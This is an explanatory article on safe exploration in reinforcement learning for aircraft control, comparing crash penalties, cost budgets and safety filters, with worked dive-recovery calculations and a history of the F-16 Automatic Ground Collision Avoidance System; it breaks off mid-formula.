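# Hard constraints versus reward penalties for safe exploration in high-consequence physical systems

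## Trial-and-error learning, penalties and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts on a machine or a simulation of one, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards actions that scored well. Engineers have applied the method to chess, video games, robots, energy systems and aircraft. A bad trial does little harm in a game but can destroy an aircraft, and often nothing shows that the trial is bad until the controller has made it. Safe exploration means learning in which safety limits hold during training as well as for the finished controller. Engineers generally pursue it either by subtracting a penalty from the score when something unsafe happens or by forbidding or replacing unsafe actions regardless of the score.

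### An autopilot that learns to hold altitude

For example, an autopilot might have to keep a small fixed-wing aircraft 100 metres above flat ground. Ten times a second, it reads the state, which in the simplest version is the height and vertical speed, and issues an action, such as an elevator deflection. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning consists of changing that rule. After every action, the autopilot receives a reward, a number that the designer has defined in advance. The reward could be minus the distance from the target height in metres, so being five metres off scores −5 and being on target scores 0. An episode is one flight, from a starting state to a time limit or a crash.

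A good policy does well over the whole flight and not just over the next tenth of a second, so the learning algorithm tries to maximise the expected discounted reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is an average over flights, which differ because of gusts and because the policy may choose partly at random. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare but very bad outcomes, so the policy with the best average may still crash occasionally.

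Working controllers of roughly this kind exist. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to bring a drone to a commanded roll, pitch and airspeed. The policy settled at these targets from more starting conditions than a conventional autopilot loop did, with comparable performance. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) put a learned attitude controller on a real drone after as little as three minutes of flight data. Other tasks need far more trials. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (2026), training ran for 6,000 episodes, and the finished policy still lost about 4,000 feet of altitude in a recovery that began near 8,500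 feet.

The danger comes from exploration, trying actions whose consequences are not yet known in order to learn from them. A common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action that looks best so far. If ε is 5 per cent and the autopilot acts ten times a second, it makes a random deflection every two seconds on average. Where actions vary continuously, designers usually add random noise to the current best action. Neither method accounts for risk. García and Fernández note that ε-greedy exploration on a hovering helicopter may result in constant crashes, because a learner exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before the state can be labelled undesirable. They conclude that in high-risk settings a learner cannot avoid such visits altogether without knowledge from outside the trials.

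### Three places to put safety

The usual division of the field also comes from García and Fernández's survey. They separated methods that change the optimisation criterion, the quantity that learning maximises, from methods that change only the exploration. The first group includes worst-case returns, weighted sums of return and risk, and returns subject to constraints. The second includes prior knowledge, demonstrations, advice from a teacher, and risk measures that guide the choice of trials. They acknowledge that the groups overlap, because a new criterion also changes which actions the learner tries. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) calls the two groups "reward shaping" and "safe exploration", and adds adversarial training as a third.

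Among methods that change the criterion, it is useful to separate penalties from budgets, because they offer different assurances about the machine's safety. Safety can then be built into the reward, the learning objective, or the channel between the policy and the machine.

A penalty changes the reward. Let $F$ be the set of failure states, for instance all those in which the aircraft has hit the ground. The learner receives

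$$r'_t = r_t - p\cdot \mathbf{1}[s_t\in F]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ is a positive number of the designer's choosing. This is the form that Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, analyse. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a harsher variant, in which a violation replaces the reward with a fixed loss at every later step, for ever.

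A penalty does not guarantee safety, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh it. Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe, with a size that depends on the discounting, the rewards and the dynamics. But the proof covers only optimal policies, and a learning algorithm runs many others before it reaches an optimal one, if it ever does. The reward may also leave something out. In the loss-of-control study, the control surfaces chattered because the reward did not penalize rapid changes of command. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in conditions unlike those of its training. The advantage of a penalty is that it requires no model of the machine, since the learner picks up the safety limits from experience. Krasowski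 and colleagues see high potential for such methods where unsafe actions cause no major damage.

The second place is the learning objective. A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward as it is and adds a separate cost $c_t$, with a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]\le d$$

Lagrangian methods solve such problems by adjusting a penalty weight during training until the policy meets the budget. The designer states how much violation is tolerable instead of guessing the penalty weight that would produce it. However, the budget limits only the average violation. Suppose the autopilot incurs a cost of 1 for every step below 30 metres, and the budget is one such step per flight, without discounting. An aircraft that dives into the ground at 20 metres a second spends a second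 and a half, or fifteen steps, below 30 metres. A policy that crashes this way on one flight in fifteen and flies the rest perfectly meets the budget exactly. A sensible designer would give the crash a cost of its own, but the budget would still limit that cost only on average.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) distinguishes a budget on average cost from two stronger constraints. One limits the probability that the state ever leaves the safe set during a run. The other must hold at every step, which is what "hard constraint" means here. A soft constraint is one that the policy may break in exchange for a penalty, or that need hold only on average. A budget acts as a hard constraint if it is zero and costs are never negative, because any violation would then exceed it. Massiani and colleagues use this fact to define safe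 controllers. However, the guarantee covers only a policy that already satisfies the budget, and earlier policies in training may still violate the constraint.

The third place is the channel through which commands reach the machine. A safety filter is a component that checks each action and replaces the unsafe ones. Let $\varphi(s,a)=1$ if the check has verified action $a$ as safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The machine then executes

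$$a_{\text{exec}}=\begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\psi$ is a backup controller, a simple and trusted rule such as "wings level, pull up". Krasowski and colleagues call this action replacement and distinguish it from action projection, which executes the verified action closest to the one the policy chose. If the policy commands ten degrees nose-down and the steepest verified command is four, projection gives four, while replacement may hand over to the pull-up. An action mask works earlier in the chain: it restricts the policy's choice to the verified set $\{a:\varphi(s,a)=1\}$ from the start, so that no unsafe command arises. The idea is older than these names. García and Fernández already describe work by Geramifard in which a yes-or-no function screens each action and a teacher's action takes the place of any that fails.

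With a filter or mask, the limit holds at every step from the first episode, provided the model behind the check is right. This follows by induction. The machine starts in a state that has a verified action, and the check passes an action only if every state it could lead to is within the limits and also has a verified action, so one is always available. The model has to cover everything the real machine and its surroundings might do, including gusts and measurement errors. Krasowski and colleagues say that the approach does not apply where no such model is available. A filter built on a statistical model learned from data gives only a probability of safety, so filtering commands does not by itself make the constraint hard. The verified actions are also usually only some of the safe ones, so the filter will refuse some harmless commands.

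### Irrecoverable states and the viable set

A safety filter must check further ahead than the next step. Suppose the aircraft is sinking at 20 metres a second, and its hardest pull-up reduces the sink rate by 5 metres a second every second. Levelling out from a sink rate of $w$ metres a second then takes at least $w^2/10$ metres of height, which here is 40 metres. At 41 metres the aircraft can still be saved. If the autopilot holds the dive for another tenth of a second, the aircraft drops to 39 metres and will hit the ground about 3.4 seconds later, even with its hardest pull-up. A filter that checked only whether the next state was above the ground would allow this command, because the aircraft is still 39 metres up when the step ends.

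Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that it is not itself a failure but every possible sequence of actions from it eventually leads to one. Their example is a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state $k$-irrecoverable if failure must follow within $k$ steps. Just after its mistake, the aircraft above is 34-irrecoverable.

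The viable set is the counterpart. It contains every state from which at least one sequence of actions keeps all hard constraints satisfied for ever. If $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the machine takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $F$ now holds all states that break a hard constraint, the viable set $V$ is the largest set of states outside $F$ such that

$$\text{for every } s\in V \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } f(s,a)\in V.$$

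From each viable state, at least one action leads to another viable state, though other actions may lead out of the set of viable states. Under disturbances, an action preserves viability only if every state that could result is viable. In the altitude example, a sinking aircraft is viable when its height exceeds $w^2/10$. Massiani and colleagues call the set of viable states the viability kernel. Terms vary, however, and *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) reserves "viable set" for the set of pairs of a state and an action that preserves viability. It calls a pair critical if its state is viable but its action can lead out of the kernel. Holding the dive at 41 metres is a critical pair. An ideal filter would block every critical pair and no other pairs.

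A designer can usually list the failures, such as hitting the ground or exceeding a load limit. Listing the irrecoverable states is much harder because they depend on how the machine moves. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) calls identifying them challenging but crucial. The difficulty also affects penalties. In the example, the penalty arrives 34 steps after the command that caused it, and a learner without a model has to connect the two through repeated crashes. For a filter, the engineer has to compute the viable set, or a smaller set with the same property, before the first flight.

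### Safe training and a safe result

"Safe" can mean that the finished policy keeps the limits, or that every policy during learning keeps them too, including the nearly random one at the start. Much of the theory of penalties addresses only the finished policy. Massiani and colleagues state in *Safe Value Functions* that they do not focus on learning safely, and the 2025 work also concerns what happens once learning has succeeded. García and Fernández found the same emphasis in most work that changes the criterion, which aimed at "a safe policy at the end".

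Safety during training doesn't guarantee a safe final policy, and a good final policy doesn't imply that training was safe. A learner trained with penalties may crash a thousand times before it reaches an excellent policy. If a filter catches every mistake, the learner may never crash in training, but its policy may still be unsafe without the filter.

Simulation can remove the second demand, because a crash in a simulator only uses some computing time, so the learner can meet as many penalties as it needs. The difficulty is then to transfer what it has learned to the real machine. García and Fernández warn that heavy optimisation in a simulator tends to exploit the simulator's simplifications, and that the result often does not carry over. Bøhn and colleagues found that training with a significant actuator delay and varied simulated dynamics was crucial for transferring their drone controller.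 Thomas and colleagues combine real trials with prediction. Their algorithm learns a model from the trials, uses it to predict a few steps ahead, and penalises predicted crashes, so that a penalty can act before the machine has crashed in that way. On simulated walking and running robots, this led to fewer violations than several methods that learn without a model, but some remained because the model is learned from trials that begin with random actions.

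A reward penalty is most likely to work where violations during training are tolerable and the learner can encounter enough of them to learn from. The case for enforcing safety independently of the reward is strongest where a single violation would destroy the machine and some states become unrecoverable before failure occurs. Enforcement also depends most on its model in these systems, because an error about which states are recoverable may become apparent only when it is too late to prevent failure.

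## A diving fighter: states from which no control input recovers

A fighter in a steep dive needs hundreds of metres to level out, and a short calculation gives the height below which it cannot recover. An onboard computer does this calculation continuously as the basis of a system that has taken control from F-16 pilots since 2014.

### The last height at which a pull-up works

Suppose a fighter dives with its wings level at an angle $\theta$ below the horizon and a constant speed $V$. To recover, it pulls up with a lift of $n$ times its own weight, which pilots call pulling $n$ g. At a moment when the dive angle is $\gamma$, gravity cancels part of the lift, and the rest bends the flight path upwards:

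$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt}=-\frac{g\,(n-\cos\gamma)}{V}$$

Meanwhile the aircraft descends at $V\sin\gamma$. Dividing the rate of descent by the rate of turn gives the height lost per radian, and integrating from level flight to the original dive angle gives the total:

$$\Delta h=\int_0^{\theta}\frac{V^2\sin\gamma}{g\,(n-\cos\gamma)}\,d\gamma=\frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}$$

For a fighter diving at 60 degrees and 250 metres a second with a limit of 5 g, $V^2/g$ is about 6,370 metres and the logarithm is 0.118. The aircraft therefore loses about 750 metres of altitude while levelling out, which takes 6.4 seconds.

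At 700 metres, this aircraft is intact, under control and has broken no limit, but it is 50 metres too low to recover. If it holds the dive, it loses 217 metres of height a second and hits the ground about 3.2 seconds later. A controller that acts 20 times a second makes 65 more decisions in that time. If the aircraft immediately pulls the full 5 g, it still hits the ground, but after 4.8 seconds and at a shallower angle of about 14 degrees.

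The boundary also depends on how quickly the controller reacts. If the pull begins 1.5 seconds late, the aircraft loses another 325 metres, which raises the boundary to about 1,075 metres. A controller that reacts at once can therefore recover an aircraft at 1,000 metres, but one that takes 1.5 seconds cannot. The table gives the boundary for three dive angles at the same speed and 5 g.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost with a 1.5 s delay | Time from last chance to impact if the dive continues |
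|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 210 m | 400 m | 1.7 s |
| 60° | 750 m | 1,075 m | 3.5 s |
| 90° | 1,420 m | 1,800 m | 5.7 s |

The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed, so at 300 metres a second the 60-degree dive needs 1,080 metres even without a delay. The formula also ignores that a real aircraft may have to roll upright first and takes time to build up the pull, both of which raise the boundary. It ignores the drag of a hard pull too, which slows the aircraft and lowers the boundary somewhat.

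Air forces call the resulting accidents controlled flight into terrain, meaning that a working aircraft hits the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* includes in this category aircraft that reach a point where nothing the pilot does can prevent impact. According to Air Force Times (2018), a pilot with the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, lost consciousness in a manoeuvre of more than 8 g before a fatal crash in April 2018. He regained consciousness about a second before impact and began to recover the aircraft. In the dive calculated above, an aircraft one second from impact is at a height of 217 metres, less than a third of what the pull-up needs.

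### Late checks and late penalties

A check that looks only one step ahead comes too late in this dive, as it does in the slower descent of the altitude example. At 20 decisions a second, it would first reject a command at a height of 11 metres.

Looking further ahead helps, but no single look-ahead time suits every dive. Suppose a filter intervenes whenever the present course would reach the ground within 3.5 seconds, which is right for the 60-degree dive. In a 30-degree dive it would intervene at about 430 metres, twice the height it needs. In a vertical dive it would intervene at about 870 metres, some 550 metres too low to recover. The filter has to predict the path of the recovery from the present speed and angle, and check whether that path clears the ground.

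A crash penalty arrives 69 decisions after the last decision that could have saved the aircraft, and the decisions in between may have been correct. A policy that pulls up as hard as it can from 700 metres still crashes and receives the same penalty as one that holds the dive, so training can discourage pulling up. Discounting also weakens the penalty's effect on the earlier decision that made the crash unavoidable.

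Each such lesson would destroy a real aircraft. Even an unusually efficient learner that halved the uncertain range of heights with every dive would need seven dives to narrow it from 2,000 metres to 16, and some of those dives would end in a crash. The result would apply to only one speed and one dive angle, and the learner would have to start again if the weight or bank angle changed.

An engineer can shorten the delay by penalising the policy as soon as it crosses the boundary, long before the crash. This makes the fatal decision much easier to identify. But it requires the same knowledge of the boundary as a filter does, and the policy still has to cross the boundary to receive the penalty. That may be acceptable in simulation, but in flight an engineer who has already calculated the boundary gains more by using it to block commands that would cross it.

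### How Auto GCAS works

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops such commands when they come from a human pilot. It uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, but it is structured as a safety filter with a backup controller. The same structure can sit behind a learned policy, as it did in later F-16 experiments.

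*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him about his altitude and then told him to pull up, and his instructor radioed him three times from another aircraft, but he was unconscious and could not respond. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

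*Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009), a NASA briefing by the project's manager, describes the method. The aircraft carries a digital map of terrain heights. The computer scans the part of the map that the aircraft could reach, groups the points by distance and keeps only the highest in each group. The result is a simple terrain profile that errs on the high side.

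The computer then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. After a short delay, the aircraft would roll to wings level, pull 5 g and climb away from the ground. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, the equipment it carries and the available thrust. The pilot flies without interference as long as the predicted path clears the terrain profile by a margin. The autopilot takes control at the last moment before that margin would be lost and flies the recovery. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

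The states that this method protects are those from which one particular manoeuvre works. Let $C$ be the set of states that break no limit, and let $\phi^{b}(t;x)$ be the state that the aircraft reaches after flying the backup manoeuvre for $t$ seconds from state $x$. Hobbs and colleagues define the protected set as

$$S=\{x : \phi^{b}(t;x)\in C\ \text{ for all } t\ge 0\}$$

A computer can simulate a manoeuvre only for a finite time, so the usual solution is to check that the simulated manoeuvre ends somewhere already known to be safe. For a fixed-wing aircraft, this may be a circling path clear of obstacles.

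The set $S$ is smaller than the viable set, which allows any sequence of commands. An aircraft that could hold 9 g throughout the dive calculated above would need only about 390 metres to level out. A filter built around a 5 g pull therefore rules out about 360 metres of airspace from which a harder pull could still recover. In exchange, engineers have only one manoeuvre to verify, the computer has little to calculate, and pilots see a recovery they know from training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots think well of the system. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres and can wait to act until only one would still work, which makes part of that airspace usable again.

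### Testing up to the boundary

Developers spent 22 years working on ground and air collision avoidance with an experimental F-16. According to Skoog, that aircraft had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots by 2009, and the system had prevented the loss of the test aircraft in 1995. A further series of tests on another F-16 ended with its 103rd flight, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the series included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

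The testers had to fly toward mountains without hitting them, so they approached the boundary from the safe side. They measured each run by its available reaction time, the number of seconds the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. Skoog prefers this to a distance because it already accounts for the dive angle, the speed and the aircraft's performance. In the table above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 190 metres in the 30-degree dive and 375 metres in the vertical one.

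The test team simulated every run before flying it. The initial flights left at least 4 seconds, and selected later ones left 3, then 2, then 1.5. The team planned no run below 1.5 seconds. The crew could stop the sequence when they were no longer comfortable continuing, and a control room on the ground could call an abort.

This was safe exploration in the sense used here, although people chose the trials. They could learn how accurate the navigation, terrain map and autopilot were near the boundary without having to cross it, because they already knew from simulation roughly where it was.

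### Intervening as late as possible

The system's three requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to impede the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues concede that this order seems strange for a collision avoidance system but say it was critical to the system's acceptance.

Under the first requirement, the system must not act on bad information. A failed navigation unit, for example, could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore stays inactive if a component it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and at speeds too low for the manoeuvre. Under the second requirement, it does not activate during landings, and the pilot can switch it off. For low flying, the pilot can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins, which provides less protection.

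Avoiding interference with the pilot takes priority over preventing collisions because a system protects nobody once pilots have switched it off. During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up", an automatic recovery when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to do that. A trigger set at twice the necessary height would prevent more crashes if pilots left the system on, but it might well prevent fewer in service because they would be more likely to switch it off.

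The designers therefore needed to define an unnecessary, or "nuisance", recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that begins with less time than that to spare comes later than an alert pilot's own would have, so it does not count as a nuisance. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes the aim as a "timely and aggressive" recovery that approaches the safety margin above the ground without entering it.

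In the 60-degree dive, the system can meet both requirements only by intervening between 750 and 1,075 metres, assuming the recovery begins without delay. Below that band the recovery comes too late, and above it the system interrupts a pilot who may still intend to pull up. The combined errors in the terrain map, the measured position and the predicted path must fit within these 325 metres, or within only 190 metres in the 30-degree dive. If they don't fit, no setting can satisfy both requirements, and the engineers must either improve the data or accept some nuisance interventions or crashes. Late intervention therefore requires a good model, and the flight tests largely served to show how good it was.

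A learned policy would change this compromise in two ways. It can't switch the filter off, as an annoyed pilot might, so an engineer could set the filter to intervene earlier during training. But a policy that explores at random may reach the boundary many times an hour, while an F-16 pilot may never reach it in a career. Even a small chance that a recovery fails then matters much more.

### Saves, and crashes it did not prevent

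The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on F-16s in September 2014, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine it saved two pilots within four months. The first was on a steep strafing run when the system pulled him out at the last second. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives the highest count for that aircraft, with 12 saves and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, but this press figure is weaker evidence than the other two.

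Calling a recovery a "save" is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada. Auto GCAS began to recover their aircraft at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, and both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped to complete it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese pilot without Auto GCAS blacked out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, then woke to his wingman's calls and flew home. A few of the saves might have ended like that without the system, but most probably would not have, since it waits until almost no time is left.

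The research laboratory says that controlled flight into terrain causes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The second figure applies when the system is installed and working. There seems to be no public count of nuisance recoveries in service, so outsiders cannot check how often the system interrupts pilots needlessly. Customers evidently accept the trade-off between preventing crashes and interrupting pilots, since Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy will begin adding the system to two more types of jet.

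Auto GCAS did not prevent one crash in South Korea, where an F-16 had a partial electrical failure 11 seconds after takeoff. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that essential systems began to fail within the next half minute, including the inertial navigation system, which shows the pilot where the horizon is, and Auto GCAS itself, which protects against hitting the ground.

A crash in Taiwan raises the same difficulty, although the aircraft did not carry Auto GCAS. An F-16V disappeared off the east coast on 6 January 2026, after its pilot reported a mission computer fault that prevented him from seeing his flight path or determining his altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes the air force's appeal for faster deliveries. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS would not have worked in this case, because it takes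 its data from the same computer.

Setting the trigger higher would not have helped in either case. In Korea the system had failed along with the aircraft's power, and in Taiwan, if the instructor is right, it would have had no data to act on. Separate sensors, power and computing would address these failures but add weight and expense. The system must also do nothing when its data are unreliable, which may be when the pilot is most disoriented. The Air Force accepts this risk because a trained pilot is normally still there to fly the aircraft. If a learning policy were flying instead, a filter that withdrew in the same way would leave an untested controller in charge. The aircraft would then need either another backup that did not depend on the failed equipment or a human pilot ready to take over.

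## Choosing the size of a crash penalty

If the crash penalty is too small, crashing can remain worthwhile, but a very large penalty makes learning slow and erratic. The right size depends on the probability of a crash, which is hard to measure when crashes are rare.

### The price of a rare crash

Suppose an autopilot can save time by flying low over a ridge. This shortcut adds $b$ to its reward and crashes the aircraft with probability $p$. Let $C$ be the penalty for a crash, and let $V$ be the reward that the autopilot can still expect from the rest of the flight. (The opening section wrote the penalty as $p$, which here stands for the probability.) The safe route is worth $V$, and the shortcut is worth $b+(1-p)V-pC$. An agent, meaning any learner that chooses actions to maximise expected reward, therefore takes the shortcut when

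$$b>p\,(C+V)$$

If the shortcut gains 1 and crashes once in 10,000 attempts, the agent refuses it only when $C+V$ exceeds 10,000, and this threshold rises to a million if the shortcut crashes once in a million attempts. The future reward $V$ adds to the deterrent because a crash forfeits it, but usually not by much. If the agent earns at most 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, $V$ is at most 100, so the penalty $C$ must be more than 9,900 in the first case.

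Even a one in 10,000 risk of crashing accumulates when it is taken with every decision. An autopilot that makes ten decisions a second has a 63 per cent chance of crashing within 17 minutes.

The inequality also shows how much risk a given penalty permits. With a penalty of a million and $V$ near zero, the agent should accept the shortcut only if it crashes less than once in a million attempts. The probability of $n$ crash-free attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and for $p = 10^{-6}$ it stays above 5 per cent until $n$ reaches about three million. The agent therefore needs about that many attempts without a crash to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is low enough. At one attempt a minute, day and night, this would take nearly six years, and a single crash would raise the number of attempts needed to about 4.7 million.

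A learner that only follows its reward does not wait for this evidence. Suppose the shortcut causes a crash once in 100,000 attempts, ten times the rate at which a penalty of a million would cancel the gain. The learner still has a 90 per cent chance of completing its first 10,000 attempts without a crash, and each attempt adds 1 to its reward. Until the first crash, the size of the penalty has no effect on the policy it learns. A simulator can run three million attempts quickly, but it only measures how often the simulated aircraft crashes, and a rare crash may depend on conditions that the simulator leaves out.

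### Delay, early exits, noise and caution

The inequality assumes that a crash immediately follows the bad decision. In the fighter's dive, the controller makes 65 more decisions between the point where the aircraft is too low to recover and the moment it hits the ground. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 65 steps away counts for 52 per cent of its nominal size. With a factor of 0.9, it counts for 0.1 per cent, so a penalty of 10,000 is equivalent to an immediate penalty of about 11.

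A discount factor closer to 1 restores the weight of the penalty. But Massiani and colleagues point out that it can also encourage failure when the task reward is negative, because more of the future negative rewards count against staying alive. Negative rewards are common, since subtracting a little reward at every step trains an agent to finish quickly. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, 400 steps remain and the designer does not discount. If the crash penalty is 100, finishing the flight gives a total of −400 and crashing at once gives −100, so the best policy is to crash immediately. In the inequality, $V$ is −400 and $C+V$ is −300, so the agent takes even a shortcut that gains nothing and is certain to cause a crash.

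*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the same effect in a chain of four states. The agent loses 1 point of reward on most steps and should reach a goal at the far end, but an unsafe state next to the start also ends the episode. With a penalty of only 1 for entering the unsafe state, the optimal policy goes there. If the actions always work, a penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice. If the agent can get stuck one step short of the goal, the time spent waiting there lowers its total reward, so the penalty must be larger still.

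Crashing no longer lets the agent avoid further losses if those losses continue after the crash, as in the penalty used by Thomas and colleagues. A designer can also make the step rewards positive, but an aircraft that can no longer recover may go on collecting them until it crashes. Massiani and colleagues computed how the choice of reward affects the penalty needed for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 at the target point, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because a satellite moving too fast to stop still earned reward as it passed. A different reward, which subtracted reward for high speed and for thrust, required a penalty of 136.

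A penalty large enough to deter a rare crash also makes the reward very noisy. With $C=10{,}000$ and $p=1/10{,}000$, the average penalty per attempt is 1, but its standard deviation is about 100, compared with a task reward of 1. A batch of 1,000 attempts at the shortcut has a 90 per cent chance of containing no crash, in which case the estimated average penalty is zero. If the batch contains one crash, the estimate is 10, ten times the true value. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the task reward takes about a million attempts, including about 100 crashes.

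The noise increases as crashes become rarer, because the penalty just large enough to deter them is $b/p$, and the noise it adds has a standard deviation of about $b/\sqrt{p}$. The table gives the figures for a shortcut that gains 1, with $V=0$.

| Crash probability | Penalty needed | Crash-free attempts to bound the risk at 95% confidence | Standard deviation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 | 10 |
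| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |

Large penalties can also stop a learner from attempting the task at all. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) notes that a robot reaching for a target moves recklessly if the collision penalty is low, while a high penalty can discourage it from exploring. Suppose a safe landing earns 50, staying aloft earns nothing, and an untrained policy crashes one landing in 20. With a crash penalty of 10,000, each attempt earns about −450 on average, so the policy soon shifts to staying aloft. A trained policy that crashed one landing in a million would earn nearly 50 per attempt, but the learner stops trying to land before it becomes that skilled.

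Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with one lava cell. Small penalties left the final policy unsafe, and large ones lengthened training.

### Penalties that are provably large enough

A designer who knew the smallest sufficient penalty could avoid much of this trouble, and two groups have tried to calculate it. Massiani and colleagues asked when every optimal policy is both safe and as good as the best safe policy. A penalty cannot reduce the value of a viable state below what a safe policy earns there, because a safe policy never pays it. An irrecoverable state always ends in failure, so a larger penalty lowers its value without limit. Once the best irrecoverable state is worth sufficiently less than the worst viable one, no optimal policy leaves the viable set. Any penalty above the following value achieves this:

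$$C^{*}=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\Delta R}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right]$$

Here $T$ is the longest time any policy can delay a failure that has become inevitable, and $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in an irrecoverable state. $\Delta R$ is the highest reward for any action that leads outside the viable set, minus the lowest reward for any action that leads into it. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy.

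The factor $1/\gamma^{T}$ offsets the discounting of a delayed crash. In the 60-degree dive, a fighter just below the boundary can delay the impact by about 6.4 seconds, or 128 decisions, by pulling up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $V_{\min}$ is 0, the formula gives a penalty of about 270 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 8 million with 0.9. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest sign of an inevitable failure. This shortens $T$ but, as in the dive, requires knowing where the boundary is.

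A penalty of 270 is much smaller than the 10,000 that the shortcut required because the theorem assumes deterministic dynamics. Each action then either keeps the aircraft viable or makes a crash certain, so $p$ in the inequality is 1 for every unsafe action and a moderate penalty is enough. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, a start in a viable state and a limit on how long a policy can delay failure.

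Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to gusts and other disturbances if "viable" states are redefined as those from which the machine can survive all of them. An action that left this smaller set only once in 10,000 attempts would still require the larger penalty. If no state meets that definition, they expect penalties to harm performance and suggest a risk budget instead.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues address random dynamics directly. Their penalty is

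$$C_{\text{minmax}}=(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa}$$

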